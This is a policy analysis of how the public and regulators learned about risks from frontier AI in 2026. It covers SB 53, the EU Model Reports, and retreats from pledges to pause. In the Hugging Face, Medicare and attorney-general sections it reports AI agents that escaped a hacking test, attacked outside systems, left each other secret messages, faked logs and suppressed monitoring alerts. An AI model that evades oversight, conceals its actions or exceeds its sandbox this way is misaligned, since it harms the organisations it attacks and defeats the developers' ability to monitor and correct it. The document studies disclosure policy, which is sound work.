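The public record on internal use consists mostly of remarks that companies chose to make. Charnock and colleagues collected several. OpenAI said its researchers had used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic wrote that its staff had widely used Mythos Preview late in the model's development, and reported a fourfold average gain in their productivity. These remarks show that both companies rely on their own models to build new ones, but not how closely anyone supervises the work.

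California's confidential summaries and the EU's Model Reports should fill this gap. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a description of how a developer has used a model, including to develop or oversee other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither set of rules specifies what information about internal models a developer should provide, so officials could receive a detailed account of how an unreleased model is used or only a general one.

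California came close to requiring companies to publish their assessments of internal models. According to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Senator Wiener told fellow legislators that, under amendments to the bill, companies would send these assessments to Cal OES confidentially "instead of" reporting them publicly. The same amendments removed the attorney general's authority to issue regulations, which he might have used to define what a summary must contain.

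Officials see fuller test results and security details than the public mainly in the EU, because the AI Office receives the whole Model Report. California's officials normally see the same redacted version as the public.

Near misses may appear in neither the public record nor regulators' files. In a September 2026 explainer carried by CNA, Reuters found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply only in particular circumstances. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its safeguards. If a model tries to disable its monitoring during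 a test and fails, none of these rules would clearly require the developer to tell anyone. A bill in Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which one of its reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

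Outsiders could find these changes by comparing each framework with the version it replaced. Counting the policies that contain a given commitment would probably have missed them. METR compared twelve policies in December 2025 and found conditions for halting a release in nine, but a policy still contains such a condition even if it requires a pause only when the company is comfortably ahead.

Some of the companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. If two developers are each six months from a dangerous model and the more careful one stops, the world still gets the model in six months from the company with weaker safeguards, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. This argument is serious, but it would excuse a company from pausing in almost any close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. It also leaves the company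 to judge for itself how far ahead it is.

The institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments can learn from these offers what the companies might accept in a negotiation, but promises to stop if everyone else stops give no company a reason to stop first.

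A regulator's file would have added little to the public record here. SB 53 makes developers publish material changes to their frameworks, so California officials and the public read the same document. The AI Office receives full frameworks from companies that signed the EU's Code, but Meta didn't sign. Publication didn't prevent any of the four companies from retreating from its old promise, but it let critics name the companies and quote what they had promised.

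### Who told the public about Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the July attack. The company hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Readers did not yet know whose agent it was. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

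On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. The company had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattacks for the test. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it called its findings preliminary. In July, it attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased one. On 26 August, it said that an internal research model had been primarily responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The change matters for disclosure because SB 53 requires no transparency report on a model used only inside the company.

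METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their investigation in late August. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A short official form would not have included this much detail.

However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much more about the agents than about the company.

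### Whether California should have received a report

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, so in the state's view OpenAI had no duty to report it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company filed a report anyway.

Lawyers could argue about Snow's conclusion. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and nobody claims that the attack caused any of these. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. They divide it into three conditions:

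- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED treats the attack as excluded because it began in a safety test. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably qualifies, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task and apparently didn't expect an attack on a real company.
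- The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The evidence on the first condition became much stronger after Snow testified. About two weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that agents had faked their logs, which looks a lot like deception. Cal OES doesn't seem to have changed its position, since it later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The incident may still not be reportable because of the third condition. But a developer has 15 days to decide whether an incident qualifies, and in this case some of the best evidence took more than a month to appear.

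New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security. A trigger this broad could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, but they argue that covering a wide range of incidents is reasonable as long as the first report is short and only serious incidents require a fuller one.

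Even a compulsory report could have been very brief. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Public accounts later answered some of these questions. There had been warnings since May, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own five days after Hugging Face's announcement, within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a report that goes only to officials.

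### What the attorney general found out

California eventually learned more by investigating. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public by then.

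If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and an agent that breaks into another company could each count as a loss of control, so the number of successful attacks may be far below 80. No court has tested the allegations, and the state has an interest in making the figure sound alarming. Still, someone who had read all of OpenAI's disclosures would have had no reason to suspect that more than 50 incidents were missing.

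The complaint also shows how little an official file can add to the public record. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some information that was already public, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI withheld details of dozens of incidents. If so, the state knew the number of incidents, which the public did not, but little more about what happened in them. Officials elsewhere seem to have had no better access. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes a coalition of 15 states that asked the company for answers.

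OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its cooperation with the attorney general. In October, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Because the lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, it could lead other developers to disclose less.

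A company's silence is weak evidence that its models haven't escaped containment. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and cautioned that they might also have happened at Meta or elsewhere. Within days, Meta disclosed one.

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index missed all of this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and OpenAI got the highest score for risk assessment, partly for its strong external testing. A later deadline would have helped only in part, because the institute's reviewers couldn't mark a company down for events that nobody outside it knew about. Some of the warning signs at OpenAI date from May, before the deadline, as does an incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Reuters didn't connect that incident to OpenAI until September.

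### The Australian Medicare portal

In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this to the Australian government 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September. California's complaint refers more generally to attacks on, and unauthorised access to, foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

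None of the American reporting rules fits this case well. Even if SB 53 had required a report, it would have gone to California's state government, and the law doesn't mention sharing reports with foreign governments. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law without anyone telling the country whose systems its agents had entered.

OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agents had done, and an early warning can be wrong. But the operator of a health portal can start checking its own records as soon as it knows there might be a problem, and waiting for a full explanation delays this. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice followed by a detailed report, which would suit this kind of incident if the notice also went to the affected organisation. They also recommend information-sharing agreements between allied governments.

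### Which channel revealed each fact, and how soon

| Fact | How the public found out | What a regulator's file would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies weakened their pledges to pause | By comparing published frameworks, as soon as each new version appeared; the AI Safety Index listed all four in July 2026 | Little: SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes within 30 days |
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, within days of the attack | Nothing required, in Cal OES's view |
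| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI announced it on 21 July | Nothing required; if the law had applied, a report to officials within 15 days |
| OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May | It emerged in late August, about three months later | Possibly a mention in a quarterly internal-use summary, if OpenAI had assessed the risk |
| About 700 agents joined the attack, and some faked their logs | METR and Redwood published it in late August, about six weeks later | Probably nothing, because incident reports need only a short description |
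| How well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked | METR and Redwood agreed not to examine this; California made allegations on 16 November | Only what the attorney general could obtain by subpoena |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California's complaint, on 16 November | The total, which OpenAI gave the attorney general, but few details |
| Agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | California's complaint referred to foreign health databases on 16 November | No clear duty to tell California; OpenAI told Australia 10 to 40 days after finding out |
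| Risks from internal models at companies with no known incident | The public has only what companies choose to disclose | A confidential summary every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets |
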